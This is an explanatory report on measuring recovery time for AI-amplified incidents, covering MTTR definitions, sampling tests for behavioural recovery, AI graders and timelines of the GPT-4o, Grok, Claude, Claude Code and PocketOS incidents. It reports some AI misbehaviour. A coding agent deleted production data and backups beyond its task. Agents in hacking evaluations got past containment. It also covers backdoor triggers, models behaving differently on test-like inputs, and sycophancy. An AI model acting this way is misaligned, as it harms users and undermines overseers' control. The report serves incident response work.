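# Mean time to recovery as a security metric for AI-amplified incidents

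## What does mean time to recovery measure, and which incidents does AI amplify?

Mean time to recovery (MTTR) is the average time a system takes to return to normal after a failure. Engineers use it for machines, websites and computer networks, and security teams use it for attacks. To compute it, they add up the recovery times of all the incidents in a period and divide by the number of incidents:

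MTTR = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

Here n is the number of incidents and each d is how long one incident lasted. A website that fails three times in a month, for 10, 20 and 60 minutes, has an MTTR of 30 minutes.

The metric comes from the maintenance of repairable equipment. *Maintainability Prediction* (US Department of Defense, 1966) gave designers four procedures for estimating how long a system would be out of action, because long downtime puts missions at risk. One procedure drew on repair records from the B-52 bomber's bombing and navigation system. An engineer using it starts with very small jobs, such as opening and closing the cover over an aircraft's radar antenna, takes a mean time and a spread for each, and combines them into the time for a whole repair. The rest of the downtime consists of logistics, a final test, and an initial delay before work begins. The procedure left the initial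 delay out of its predictions because the methods for estimating it still needed work. In security, this delay is often the longest part of an incident.

A companion metric, mean time between failures (MTBF), measures how often failures happen. It is total operating time divided by the number of failures. The National Research Council pointed out in *Reliability Metrics* (2015) that no system has a single true MTBF, because stress, usage and maintenance all change it.

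Together the two metrics give availability, the share of time for which the system works. Suppose a system runs for U hours, is down for D hours and fails N times. Its availability is U / (U + D). Dividing top and bottom by N turns U into U/N, which is the MTBF, and D into D/N, which is the MTTR:

Availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

A system with 720 hours up and 6 hours down has an availability of 720 / 726, or 99.2%. Availability is the same whether the 6 hours came from one failure (MTBF 720, MTTR 6) or from three failures of two hours each (MTBF 240, MTTR 2). Halving the MTTR raises availability exactly as much as doubling the MTBF, and either change would bring this system to 99.6%.

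That equivalence is one reason to measure recovery. Prevention sometimes fails, and faster recovery then limits the loss. If a faulty assistant gives 40 customers an hour the wrong refund advice, a team that stops it after two hours has 80 customers to put right, and a team that notices the next morning, 16 hours in, has 640. Real breaches also cost more when they last longer. According to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a trade-press account of IBM's annual survey of breached organisations, breaches that lasted less than 200 days cost $4.32 million on average and longer ones $5.65 million. SecureWorld attributes almost all of the difference to speed. The survey doesn't fully support this, because a breach that is hard to find may also be bigger to begin with.

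### One abbreviation, five clocks

The R in MTTR can stand for repair, recovery, respond or resolve, according to *MTBF, MTTR, MTTA, MTTF*, a guide from Atlassian, which sells incident-management software. Security teams also use a fifth meaning, remediate, by which they usually mean removing the weakness that let the incident happen. These are different measurements, and they can give different times for the same incident.

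Say a team releases faulty code at 14:00. An alert goes off at 14:05 and an engineer starts work at 14:08. At 14:20 the engineer completes a rollback to an earlier version that worked. The next day, the team finds the bug and releases corrected code at 15:30.

| Reading of "R" | Start | End | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | failure, 14:00 | service normal, 14:20 | 20 minutes |
| Respond | alert, 14:05 | service normal, 14:20 | 15 minutes |
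| Repair | work begins, 14:08 | service normal, 14:20 | 12 minutes |
| Resolve | failure, 14:00 | corrected code, 15:30 next day | 25 hours 30 minutes |
| Remediate | discovery, 14:05 | weakness removed, 15:30 next day | 25 hours 25 minutes |

So the team can correctly report an MTTR of either 12 minutes or more than a day. Even the time to resolve depends on which hours are counted. Atlassian notes that teams most often use business hours, and with an office day from 9:00 to 17:00, the same resolution time drops to nine and a half hours.

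Which incidents a team counts matters as much as how it times them. DORA, a long-running research programme on how software teams work, included MTTR in its measures from its first study in 2014. In 2023, the researchers renamed it "failed deployment recovery time" and narrowed it to failures that follow a change to the running software (Harvey, 2026, *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics*). The older definition also covered failures with outside causes, such as a data centre losing power. The narrower definition excludes some failures of AI systems. A new prompt that makes a chatbot give bad advice would count as a failed deployment, but a model that grows less accurate because its users have started asking different questions would not, since nobody deployed anything.

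### The timeline of an incident

A recovery time means little without defined start and end points. Seven such points cover most of what people want to measure when an AI system is involved.

| Moment | What marks it |
|---|---|
| Onset | The failure or harm begins; often known only afterwards |
| Detection | A person or a monitoring tool notices it |
| Containment | Further harm stops, even if the system is off or limited |
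| Service recovery | The system answers requests again at normal speed and error rates |
| Behavioural recovery | Tests show that the rate of bad outputs or actions is back within a limit fixed in advance |
| Removal of the cause | The fault or weakness behind the incident is gone |
| Repair of the harm | Affected people and systems are whole again, for instance through refunds or restored data |

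The moments can come in a different order, and some incidents skip one. Rolling back to a known-good version (an earlier model, prompt and configuration whose behaviour someone tested and accepted) can achieve behavioural recovery days before anyone understands the cause. Refunds can go out while engineers are still looking for the bug.

Engineers developed classical MTTR for servers, networks and control loops. In those systems, recovery means putting a failed component back into service, according to *MTTR-A* (2025), which adapts the metric to groups of AI agents. Classical MTTR doesn't need to track behavioural recovery because, for most purposes, a server that answers can be assumed to answer correctly. A language model, however, can reply to every request in under a second and be wrong in a tenth of them. According to *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on operational resilience,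 AI typically fails through degradation rather than outage. The paper recommends that firms set a limit on incorrectness as well as on downtime, and decide beforehand when a degrading model counts as failed. Without such a limit, firms have no defined point at which to record the start of an incident or its recovery.

Repair is also less clearly defined for AI systems. Standard reliability analysis in the US Department of Defense assumes that a repaired item is "as good as new". The National Research Council considers "as bad as old" more realistic for many complex systems, where replacing one part leaves the other worn parts in place. Neither description fits a retrained model, which may have lost the original fault and gained another. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) count retraining and tightening permissions as repairs. They insist that a team retest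 whatever the change affects, because evidence about the old configuration may no longer hold for the new one.

Different teams measure different stretches of this timeline. Reliability teams, who keep online services running, usually count from onset to service recovery, while security teams more often count up to containment. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), for example, gives a mean of 181 days to identify a breach and another 60 to contain it. SecureWorld reports that the figures a year later were 183 and 64 days, which means about three quarters of the 247-day total passed before anyone identified the breach.

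IBM treats an organisation as recovered only when business is back to normal in the affected areas, it has met obligations such as fines, customers and employees trust it again, and it has put safeguards in place against future breaches. This definition combines restoring service, removing the cause and repairing much of the harm. By this standard, 65% of the organisations in the 2025 survey were still recovering, and of those that had recovered, 76% had taken more than 100 days.

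The two habits conflict when a team deals with a misbehaving model by switching it off. The security team considers the incident contained at the shutdown, which is when the reliability team's outage begins, so their figures cover separate periods even if both log the event honestly.

### Three kinds of AI-amplified incident

"AI-amplified incident" has no settled definition. Even the broader term "AI incident" has several, some of which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) compares. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes alleged harm and near harm if an AI system played a part. The AIAAIC Repository, a similar collection, also includes potential harm but requires the event to have become public. The OECD's stricter definition, quoted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), requires actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property,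 communities or the environment. The OECD classifies events that could plausibly lead to such harm as "AI hazards".

Counting near misses as incidents changes the MTTR. Near misses are often short because someone caught them in time, so an organisation that includes them may report a much lower average than another with the same record of real harm.

Amplification has at least one formal measure, the "AI Amplification Ratio", which *Quantifying AI Impact in Post-Compromise Incident Response* (Abid and Nanda, 2025) defines as the number of an attacker's actions that used AI divided by the attacker's total actions. The idea is sensible, but the rating scale doesn't fit the formula. The ratio can never exceed 1, yet the scale rates anything up to 1.0 as "good" and reserves "poor" for values above 2.0, so every attack would rate as good under the formula as written. The ratio also counts only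 attackers' actions, so it doesn't cover a model that goes wrong on its own.

A broader working definition is more useful for measuring recovery. Under this definition, an incident is AI-amplified if its cause, speed or scale depends on an AI system. This covers three kinds of event.

In the first kind of incident, a model misbehaves while its service stays up. Pan and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline's chatbot gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares. A monitor that checks only whether the chatbot replies would have missed the error.

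In the second, an agent damages other systems. An agent is an AI system that acts through software tools instead of only producing text. Pan and colleagues report that, in evaluations of hacking ability, agents got past the intended containment or used open network connections, and affected real systems outside the test. The evaluators had reduced or disabled the ordinary safeguards, so these cases show what agents can do with weak barriers rather than how often this happens in normal use.

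In the third, an attacker uses AI. Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes an operator whose AI agents produced nearly 80 software modules and more than 70 techniques for evading detection, and who later used the output to deploy ransomware and steal data. The techniques were not new, but the agents reduced weeks of manual trial and error to days. Sophos sells security services and has a commercial interest in reporting such threats, but the OECD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks Target Autonomous AI Agents and Enterprises* (2025), an entry in its incident monitor, also classes attackers' use of AI to scale and speed up attacks as an AI incident.

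Researchers who classify incidents make similar distinctions. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, separates harm that arises in a system's own outputs from harm caused by someone using a working system against a victim. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) records whether the agent acted, the AI was the target, or a human acted on the AI's output.

The third kind is becoming common. In IBM's 2025 survey, 16% of breaches involved attackers who used AI. SecureWorld reports that the share was one in four malicious breaches in 2026. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports a 56% increase, which matches a rise from 16% to 25%. These figures depend on victims knowing whether the attacker used AI, and often they can't. Abid and Nanda recommend treating an action as conventional when nobody can confirm that AI was involved, a cautious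 rule that will miss some cases.

A shared timeline for the three kinds of incident is useful because it makes their differences visible, but an average across all three would mix recoveries of different things. Another fair objection to grouping them is that people who work on safety and people who work on security ask different questions. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) explains that safety protects outsiders from the AI system, while security protects the AI system from malicious outsiders. After a failure like Air Canada's, the model's behaviour has to recover. After an agent has damaged other systems, the agent must stop or change, and its victims must restore what it broke, possibly in a different organisation that times its recovery separately. When an attacker uses AI, the defender has no model to roll back, and only the attacked systems can recover.

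Attacks on AI systems can be either AI-amplified incidents or ordinary data breaches. About one in five organisations in IBM's 2026 survey reported a breach of an AI model or application, often caused by familiar problems such as compromised connections between programs, vulnerable applications and badly configured cloud accounts. If an attacker plants instructions that make an agent leak customer records, the incident is AI-amplified because the agent's behaviour causes the damage. Copying the same records from an AI product's unlocked storage folder is an ordinary data breach, because the AI made the theft neither faster nor larger.

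## When has a model's behaviour recovered?

A language model has recovered when its wrong or harmful answers are rare enough again. They don't have to stop entirely, because the model gave some before the incident too. A reply doesn't show that the model has recovered, since it can answer every request and still be failing. Somebody has to decide what "rare enough" is and then measure how often the bad answers occur.

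Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic gate checked the agent's test conversations and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed programmed check. The gate failed none of the 100 conversations in one run, but human review of the same conversations found 23 distinct defects. The agent's known faults included adding items to the cart that the customer hadn't ordered and not placing orders the customer had confirmed. The researchers generated the conversations with software and favoured difficult ones, so the count doesn't measure how often real customers met these faults. A gate like this can detect only service recovery, so anyone who used it to time an incident would have recorded recovery when the agent started replying, even if it still got orders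 wrong.

### What the security standards require

The Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists outcomes that organisations use to plan their security. Two of them concern the end of a recovery. Under RC.RP-05, an organisation verifies the integrity of what it has restored and confirms normal operating status. Under RC.RP-06, it declares the end of recovery "based on criteria".

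*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's guide to applying its Cybersecurity Framework to incidents, with recommendations for each of the framework's outcomes. It recommends that before a restored system goes back into production, the team look for signs of compromise, fix the root causes, and check that the restoration was correct and adequate. For RC.RP-06, the outcome that covers declaring the end of recovery, it recommends writing a report on the incident and leaves the criteria for that declaration to the organisation.

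The advice on root causes is hard to apply to a model. A team that took it literally after a rollback would keep a working older model switched off until it knew why the newer version failed. There may also be no single cause. Microsoft warns in its 2026 guidance *Incident response for AI* that bad behaviour can come from training data, fine-tuning, retrieved documents and the user's context acting together, and that an investigation may never isolate one defect.

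NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a draft version of the framework for AI, adds little on this point. For organisations securing their own AI systems, the entry under both outcomes is that standard cybersecurity practices apply. The draft does call for organisations to validate the accuracy and false-positive rate of AI tools that defend a network before confirming normal operation. So a company has instructions to test the behaviour of its AI intrusion detector after an incident, but not that of its customer chatbot. This may change, since NIST's project page lists the public comments on the draft as still under review.

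*AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an open project that writes security guidance, gives more specific recovery steps. A team rebuilds or retrains the model from a trusted baseline, tests it for robustness and bias, and validates it against performance and fairness thresholds before the full relaunch. The team also tries to reproduce the attack, and it restores capabilities in phases under closer monitoring. The recovery steps don't give values for the thresholds.

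Microsoft explains that one harmless answer to the prompt that caused a failure is weak evidence of a repair, because a model can answer the same prompt harmfully today and harmlessly tomorrow. In ordinary software, the same input produces the same output, so one successful replay shows that the fix works. If a prompt triggers the failure 30% of the time, an unrepaired model will pass a single replay 70% of the time and ten replays in a row about 3% of the time. Microsoft therefore recommends sustained testing under varied conditions, with a watch period after each stage of the repair. It sets targets for the early stages (to reduce active harm within an hour and widen the protections over the next 24 hours) but doesn't specify a pass mark for the tests or a length for the watch period.

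None of this guidance includes a numerical test for whether a model's behaviour has recovered. A single threshold for every system would make little sense because, as Microsoft points out, inaccurate medical information is more serious than inaccurate trivia. A common method for choosing each system's threshold would be more reasonable, and manufacturing already has one.

### A test of behavioural recovery

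A factory that can't inspect a whole batch draws a random sample of n items and accepts the batch if at most c of them are defective. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, a page of its statistics handbook, gives the probability of accepting a large batch in which a share p of the items is defective:

P(accept) = Σ (from d = 0 to c) of [n! / (d!(n − d)!)] · pᵈ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵈ

Each term is the chance of finding exactly d defective items. The inspector picks n and c to control two risks: rejecting a good batch (the producer's risk) and accepting a bad one (the consumer's risk). For a model, the items are outputs and p is the violation rate. The producer's risk is keeping a recovered model out of service, and the consumer's risk is declaring recovery too early.

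For the assistant that gave customers wrong refund advice, the team first states the rule, for example that the assistant must not promise a refund the written policy excludes. Two people applying that rule to the same answer will usually agree, which they couldn't do with "be helpful". Some disagreement remains even with a shared codebook. When Zhang and colleagues had two annotators use one to label 80 conversations, the annotators agreed on 72, but one found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9. The same people should therefore grade both the baseline and the recovery test, or at least the graders should follow the same procedure for both.

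The rule also determines what counts as one output. In one of the ordering agent's test conversations, a customer mentions a dairy allergy and then tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. The agent's last reply may look fine unless the grader knows what is in the cart. For rules like that, the grader has to treat the whole conversation as one output.

The team next needs a baseline, which is the violation rate before the incident. If it finds 10 violations in 10,000 outputs, its estimate is 0.1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. A careful team grades a larger sample before any incident to narrow this range.

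The limit, here 0.2%, must be clearly above the baseline, because the team cannot distinguish a rate of 0.10% from one of 0.11% with any sample of practical size. The team should set the limit in advance, because people under pressure to reopen a service will find reasons to accept 0.3%.

Live traffic is the most realistic source of test inputs, but real customers receive the violations. At the limit, 10,000 live outputs include about 20 wrong answers about refunds. Replaying logged inputs through the repaired model harms nobody and is much faster for a small service, which might need weeks to collect 10,000 new conversations. The logs should come from ordinary traffic as well as from the incident, because the formula assumes a random sample of the inputs the model will receive. Replay works less well for long conversations, since a customer would have reacted differently to a different answer.

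The last step is to decide whether the model has recovered. Requiring zero violations in 1,500 outputs protects customers well enough, but it would reject nearly four out of five good repairs. A model exactly at the 0.2% limit would pass with probability 0.998¹⁵⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a pass puts the 95% upper bound on the violation rate near 0.2%. A fully recovered model, with a violation rate of 0.1%, would pass with probability 0.999¹⁵⁰⁰, or only 22%.

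A larger sample with some violations allowed does better. The times below assume that the team grades 1,000 outputs an hour.

| Outputs graded | Violations allowed | Recovered model (0.1%) passes | Model at the limit (0.2%) passes | Grading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0 | 22% | 5% | 1.5 hours |
| 5,000 | 4 | 44% | 3% | 5 hours |
| 10,000 | 12 | 79% | 4% | 10 hours |
| 15,700 | 22 | 95% | 5% | about 16 hours |

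Verifying 10,000 outputs takes ten hours. If a fault appears at 14:00 and a rollback finishes at 14:20, service recovery takes 20 minutes. If grading then starts at once and the model passes, behavioural recovery comes at 00:20, 10 hours and 20 minutes after the fault, and ten of those hours are verification. Ten teams of graders working in parallel would cut the total to an hour and 20 minutes, though the repair itself would still take 20 minutes.

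The choice of limit has a similar effect. If the organisation accepted a limit of 0.3%, about 5,250 outputs and a pass mark of 9 would keep both risks at or below 5%, and verification would take a little over five hours instead of sixteen. Rarer harms need larger samples. With a baseline of 0.01% and a limit of 0.02%, every sample size in the table grows tenfold. Readers can therefore compare two behavioural recovery times only if both are reported with the limit, the sample size and the pass mark.

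### When software does the grading

Teams that can't wait ten hours usually use another language model as the grader. Suppose this grader catches every real violation but also flags 1% of acceptable answers. It would flag about 110 of 10,000 outputs from a recovered model, made up of the 10 violations and about 100 good answers. It would flag about 120 from a model at the limit. Both models would fail a pass mark of 12 every time, and the two counts are hard to tell apart because chance alone moves each by about 10 in either direction.

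Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, deal with this by moving the limit. If TPR is the share of real violations that the grader flags and FPR the share of acceptable outputs that it flags, a true limit α corresponds to a flagged rate of

α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · α

For this grader, α′ is 1.198%, compared with 1.099% for the recovered model. Even if the team knew the grader's error rates exactly, it would need about 125,000 outputs to distinguish the two with 5% risks, eight times as many as it would need with perfect grading.

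The team has to estimate those error rates from answers that humans have labelled, and Feng and colleagues lower the pass mark further because the estimates are uncertain. Suppose humans have labelled 1,000 acceptable answers and the grader wrongly flagged 10 of them. With 10,000 graded outputs, their formula puts the pass mark at a flagged rate of about 0.65%. That is below the grader's 1% false-positive rate, so even a model that never broke the rule would almost certainly fail. One illustration in their experiments used a failure limit of 25%, where a 1% grader error hardly matters, but at a limit of 0.2% the same error decides whether the model passes.

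The alternative is to correct the measured rate after the fact. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adapts a formula that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the same as TPR, and specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that the grader lets through, here 99%. A flagged rate of 1.1% then gives a true rate of about 0.1%. If the specificity is really 98.9%, the same flagged rate gives a true rate of zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction also becomes unstable when the grader is weak, because the denominator shrinks.

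Missed violations are more dangerous than false alarms because they make a model look recovered. In one batch of conversations with the ordering agent, the automatic gate caught 2 of the 9 recurring faults that humans found. A grader that caught one violation in five and raised no false alarms would pass a model at the limit almost every time, and a model at four times the limit about one time in five. If a grader flags nothing, no formula can recover the true rate. Zhang and colleagues show that the correction then returns zero or less, whatever that rate is.

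People have less to read if software screens the 10,000 outputs and they check only what it flags. They would read about 110 answers from the recovered model, which takes minutes, and their checks would remove the false positives from the count. The misses would remain, so people also have to read a random sample of what the software passed.

### Checking more than once

The percentages in the table hold only if the team fixes the sample size, grades everything and decides once. In practice, teams look at the results as they come in, or run the test again after a failure. Suppose a model is exactly at the limit and the team declares recovery after any clean batch of 1,500. The chance of wrongly passing the model is 5% with one batch and 40% with ten. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that an analyst who keeps checking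 an ordinary significance test as data come in is certain to get a false positive eventually.

They recommend tests that stay valid however often the team checks the results. The simplest kind works like a bet against the claim that the model's violation rate is still at or above the limit. The team starts with a score of 1. Each clean output multiplies the score by 0.999/0.998, the ratio of its probability at a violation rate of 0.1% to its probability at the limit of 0.2%. Each violation halves the score (0.001/0.002). The team declares recovery when the score reaches 20. If the model is still at or above the limit, the expected score never exceeds 1, and the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

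Passing this test takes about 3,000 outputs if there are no violations, and each violation adds roughly 700. A recovered model needs about 9,700 on average, close to the fixed plan's 10,000. It will always pass this test eventually, whereas it fails the fixed plan 21% of the time. However, nobody knows beforehand how long the test will run.

The evaluation method in *CELEUS* (2026), which uses scores of the same family, requires the model to be fixed before anyone draws the test inputs. A team that adjusts the prompt during the test has a new system and must restart the score. The method also has to suit rare events. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a general-purpose bound on a violation rate that also stays valid however often a team checks the results, but after 10,000 outputs its margin of error is still 1.8 percentage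 points, nine times the limit in this example. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 3.4 million outputs.

### Cases that a violation rate doesn't settle

Sometimes there is no known-good version. The product may be new, or every earlier model may have had the fault. Backups can also be faulty, which is why NIST advises testing stored models and datasets for poisoning and drift. Without a trustworthy baseline, the team has to decide how much harm it can accept and test the repaired model against that limit. Until a model passes, the incident is at best contained, even if a restricted version is serving customers.

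A system can return to its baseline and still be unacceptable. If the refund assistant was wrong in 2% of cases before the incident and 10% during it, it has recovered once it returns to 2%, but that error rate is still too high. It therefore helps to set one limit for deciding whether the incident is over and another for deciding whether the system should run at all. After an incident, investigators also find violations that have continued since launch. These belong in a separate record with an onset at launch, or the first incident will appear to have lasted for months.

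Failures with rare triggers are harder to detect. CoSAI gives the example of a backdoor, a hidden function planted by an attacker, that makes a model classify harmful content as safe when the input contains a secret phrase. If the phrase occurs in one input in a million, a random sample of 10,000 has a 1% chance of containing it. An average can also hide more ordinary failures. If 2% of a model's conversations are in Mandarin, and it breaks the rule in 5% of those and nowhere else, its overall rate is 0.1%, so it would count as fully recovered.

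The remedy is a second test aimed at the suspected weakness. For a known trigger, 300 replays without a failure put the upper bound on the failure rate for those inputs at about 1%. When the trigger is unknown, Zhou and colleagues point out that passing a targeted set of tests doesn't prove a system is robust, although finding a failure proves it isn't. They show that a pass can count as proof, given enough testing, if the tester's search would eventually find any group of failing inputs above a chosen size. A secret phrase is far below any size a team could choose in practice.

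If a model behaves differently on inputs that look like a test, the sample doesn't represent its behaviour in use, and collecting more test outputs doesn't help. For example, if the model breaks the rule in 0.1% of test conversations and 0.5% of real ones, a larger test only measures the 0.1% more precisely. The team can make replayed inputs indistinguishable from live ones, with real formatting, real histories and no placeholder names, and it can grade a sample of live outputs after the relaunch. If the live rate is clearly higher than the test rate, the earlier declaration of recovery was wrong and the incident is still open. Live grading finds failures only after customers have been exposed to them, which is a good reason to bring the model back to a small share of customers first.

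### Should recovery mean a safer system than before?

All of this treats recovery as a return to an earlier or an agreed state. Moore (2026), in *The Metric AI Security is Missing*, rejects that aim, arguing that an agent restored to its previous state gets back the same weak guardrails, excessive permissions and ambiguous instructions that allowed the incident. Moore is chief security strategist at Exabeam, which sells tools for monitoring AI agents. Moore instead proposes "mean time to durable improvement", measured from when someone detects the unsafe behaviour until the team has verified that it can't be "trivially repeated" and that the system is safer than before. That period includes containment, analysis of the causes, stronger guardrails, a review of permissions, retraining or revalidation, and changes in governance.

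Under this definition, a return to the unacceptable baseline of 2% wrong answers would never count as recovery. A team also can't improve its figures by rolling back quickly and leaving the cause in place, which matters if the same failure tends to return. The definition also fits Nelson and colleagues' advice to fix root causes before a system goes back into production.

If recovery means making the model safer than it was before the incident, it is hard to tell when recovery is complete. "Safer" has no unit, and a determined attacker may still be able to repeat a behaviour that nobody can repeat trivially. Suppose the definition requires the violation rate to fall from 0.1% to 0.05%. Showing that the new rate is below the old one, with 5% risks of error, takes about 31,400 graded outputs, twice as many as showing a return to within 0.2%. If the next incident has to end in another halving,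 the sample doubles again. The definition also requires an improvement when the earlier state was already good, for instance after a corrupted data feed that the team has since replaced. Much of the measured time would depend on committees and suppliers, and some incidents might never close.

Moore's criticism applies mainly to MTTR meaning "mean time to respond", which can end as soon as the visible symptom is gone. It applies less to behavioural recovery with a tested limit, because a team that considers the old state unsafe can set the limit below the old rate. Moore doesn't want to abolish MTTR, and warns that organisations lose clarity when they merge the two measures into one number. Durable improvement works better as a later entry on the timeline, next to removal of the cause, with its own date and evidence. Customers who need to know whether the refund assistant is giving correct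 answers today shouldn't have to wait for the governance review.

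## How long did recovery take in recorded AI incidents?

Outages and slowdowns are the easiest AI failures to time, because error rates and response times in the logs mark their start and end. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, studied such failures from inside Microsoft, on a platform that runs language models for customers. They covered all 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025. Microsoft rates incidents from 0 (most critical) to 4. Of the 156, 129 were level 2 and 27 were level 2.5, an internal label for equally damaging problems that staff resolve during business hours. The level 2.5 incidents may have longer recovery times, since they can wait overnight or over a weekend.

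Five engineers sorted the incidents by cause. About 60% were failures of the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and most of those were timeouts or exhausted resources. A second labelling of 31 incidents matched the first in about 90% of cases (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.89). This agreement supports the counts of causes, but not the accuracy of the timestamps.

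Monitoring caught 115 of the incidents (74%) before any customer reported them. In 44 (28%), engineers had to write a hotfix, an urgent change to code or configuration. In 75 (48%), staff only watched, typically because the problem was resolving on its own. Almost half of the recovery times therefore reflect how long a fault lasted more than how fast anyone repaired it.

Ranganathan and colleagues measured "time to mitigate" from an incident's onset to its mitigation. The 75th percentile was about 32 hours in April and 49 hours in May, so a quarter of May's incidents took more than two days to mitigate. They attribute the rise to manual work, and hotfixes took longest because engineers had to validate them. Outsiders can't calculate an MTTR because these figures are percentiles and Microsoft keeps the raw data confidential.

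The study covers one provider for three months and contains very few failures of output quality. Invalid output accounts for about 19% of the 25 incidents that came from model configuration, or roughly five of all 156 incidents. These were mostly technical faults, such as encoding errors, that leave the output visibly malformed. The best evidence on models that gave fluent but bad answers is in postmortems, the accounts that companies publish after an incident.

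### Five incidents and their timelines

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the problem was clear by Sunday. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the user's message), which removed much of the harm. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

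The next case involved three overlapping faults. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's systems began sending some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. From 29 August, a routine change to how traffic was shared between servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Changes on 25 and 26 August introduced two more bugs. One put stray Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes dropped the most probable next word. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives separate dates for each repair, between 2 and 16 September.

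xAI's chatbot Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X, failed more visibly. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, an update brought a set of outdated instructions back into use, and Grok began posting antisemitic replies and praising Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's statement that staff noticed the next morning and that the update was live for 16 hours before they disabled the chatbot. That puts the shutdown at about 3 p.m. Late on Friday 11 July, xAI announced that it had removed the old code and restructured the system.

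On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the customer data of PocketOS, which sells booking software to car-rental firms. PocketOS's founder, Crane, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent (Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine task in the test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The volume held both the live data and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds. By Saturday, PocketOS was running on a three-month-old copy, without any of the bookings made since. Railway restored the missing data on Sunday, according to Leib's (2026) ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*.

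The best-documented behavioural failure of 2026 concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, and it reversed this on 7 April. On 26 March it introduced a bug that made the tool keep discarding its earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for over an hour. It fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the code worse, and it removed the instruction on 20 April.

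| Incident | Onset | Detection | Containment | Service recovery | Declared recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2025 | 24 April; hour missing | 27 April; hour missing | Partial late on 27 April, full about 29 April | Service stayed up | By 2 May |
| Claude, 2025 | 5 August (first bug) | Late August; day missing | By 16 September; date missing for Amazon's cloud | Service stayed up | 9 September for two bugs, 17 September for the whole incident |
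| Grok, 2025 | 7 July, about 11 p.m. | Morning of 8 July; hour missing | 8 July, about 3 p.m. | Missing | Late on 11 July |
| PocketOS, 2026 | 24 April, afternoon | Within 10 minutes | After 9 seconds | By 25 April, with old data; hour missing | 26 April |
| Claude Code, 2026 | 4 March (first change) | Early March; day missing | 20 April | Service stayed up | 23 April |

The table has no column for behavioural recovery because it would be empty. None of the companies published rates of bad outputs from before and after the incident, so nobody can say when the rate returned to within a limit. For GPT-4o, OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. OpenAI went back to a version that users had complained about less, and only afterwards began adding such a test.

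In the PocketOS case, the harm stopped, but the agent's behaviour may not have changed. Railway changed its systems so that the same deletion could be undone. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) noted that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented on its part in the incident by the time the data came back.

### How far the choice of clock moves the result

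Each of these incidents supports several recovery times, all of them correct for some definition.

| Incident | Short clock | Middle clock | Long clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Start to end of rollback: about 1 day | Detection to end of rollback: about 2 days | Onset to end of rollback: about 5 days |
| Claude, 2025 (first bug only) | Sharp worsening to first release of the fix: 6 days | Onset to first release of the fix: 30 days | Onset to completed release: 42 days, longer on Amazon's cloud |
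| Grok, 2025 | Detection to shutdown: roughly 3 to 9 hours | Onset to shutdown: 16 hours | Onset to declared repair: about 4 days |
| PocketOS, 2026 | Contact with Railway's chief executive to data restored: 30 minutes | Deletion to service on old data: at most about 30 hours | Deletion to data restored: about 2 days |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Last change to its removal: 4 days | Average over the three changes: 18 days | First change to last repair: 47 days |

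The gap is widest for PocketOS, where the longer recovery time is about a hundred times the shorter one. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the team restored the backups 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. But Crane had written to Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, and quotes a reply from Cooper. Measured from that message, recovery took about two days. The 30-minute figure is useful for judging how fast Railway could restore a volume once the right person was working on it, and the two-day figure for judging how long the customer went without the data.

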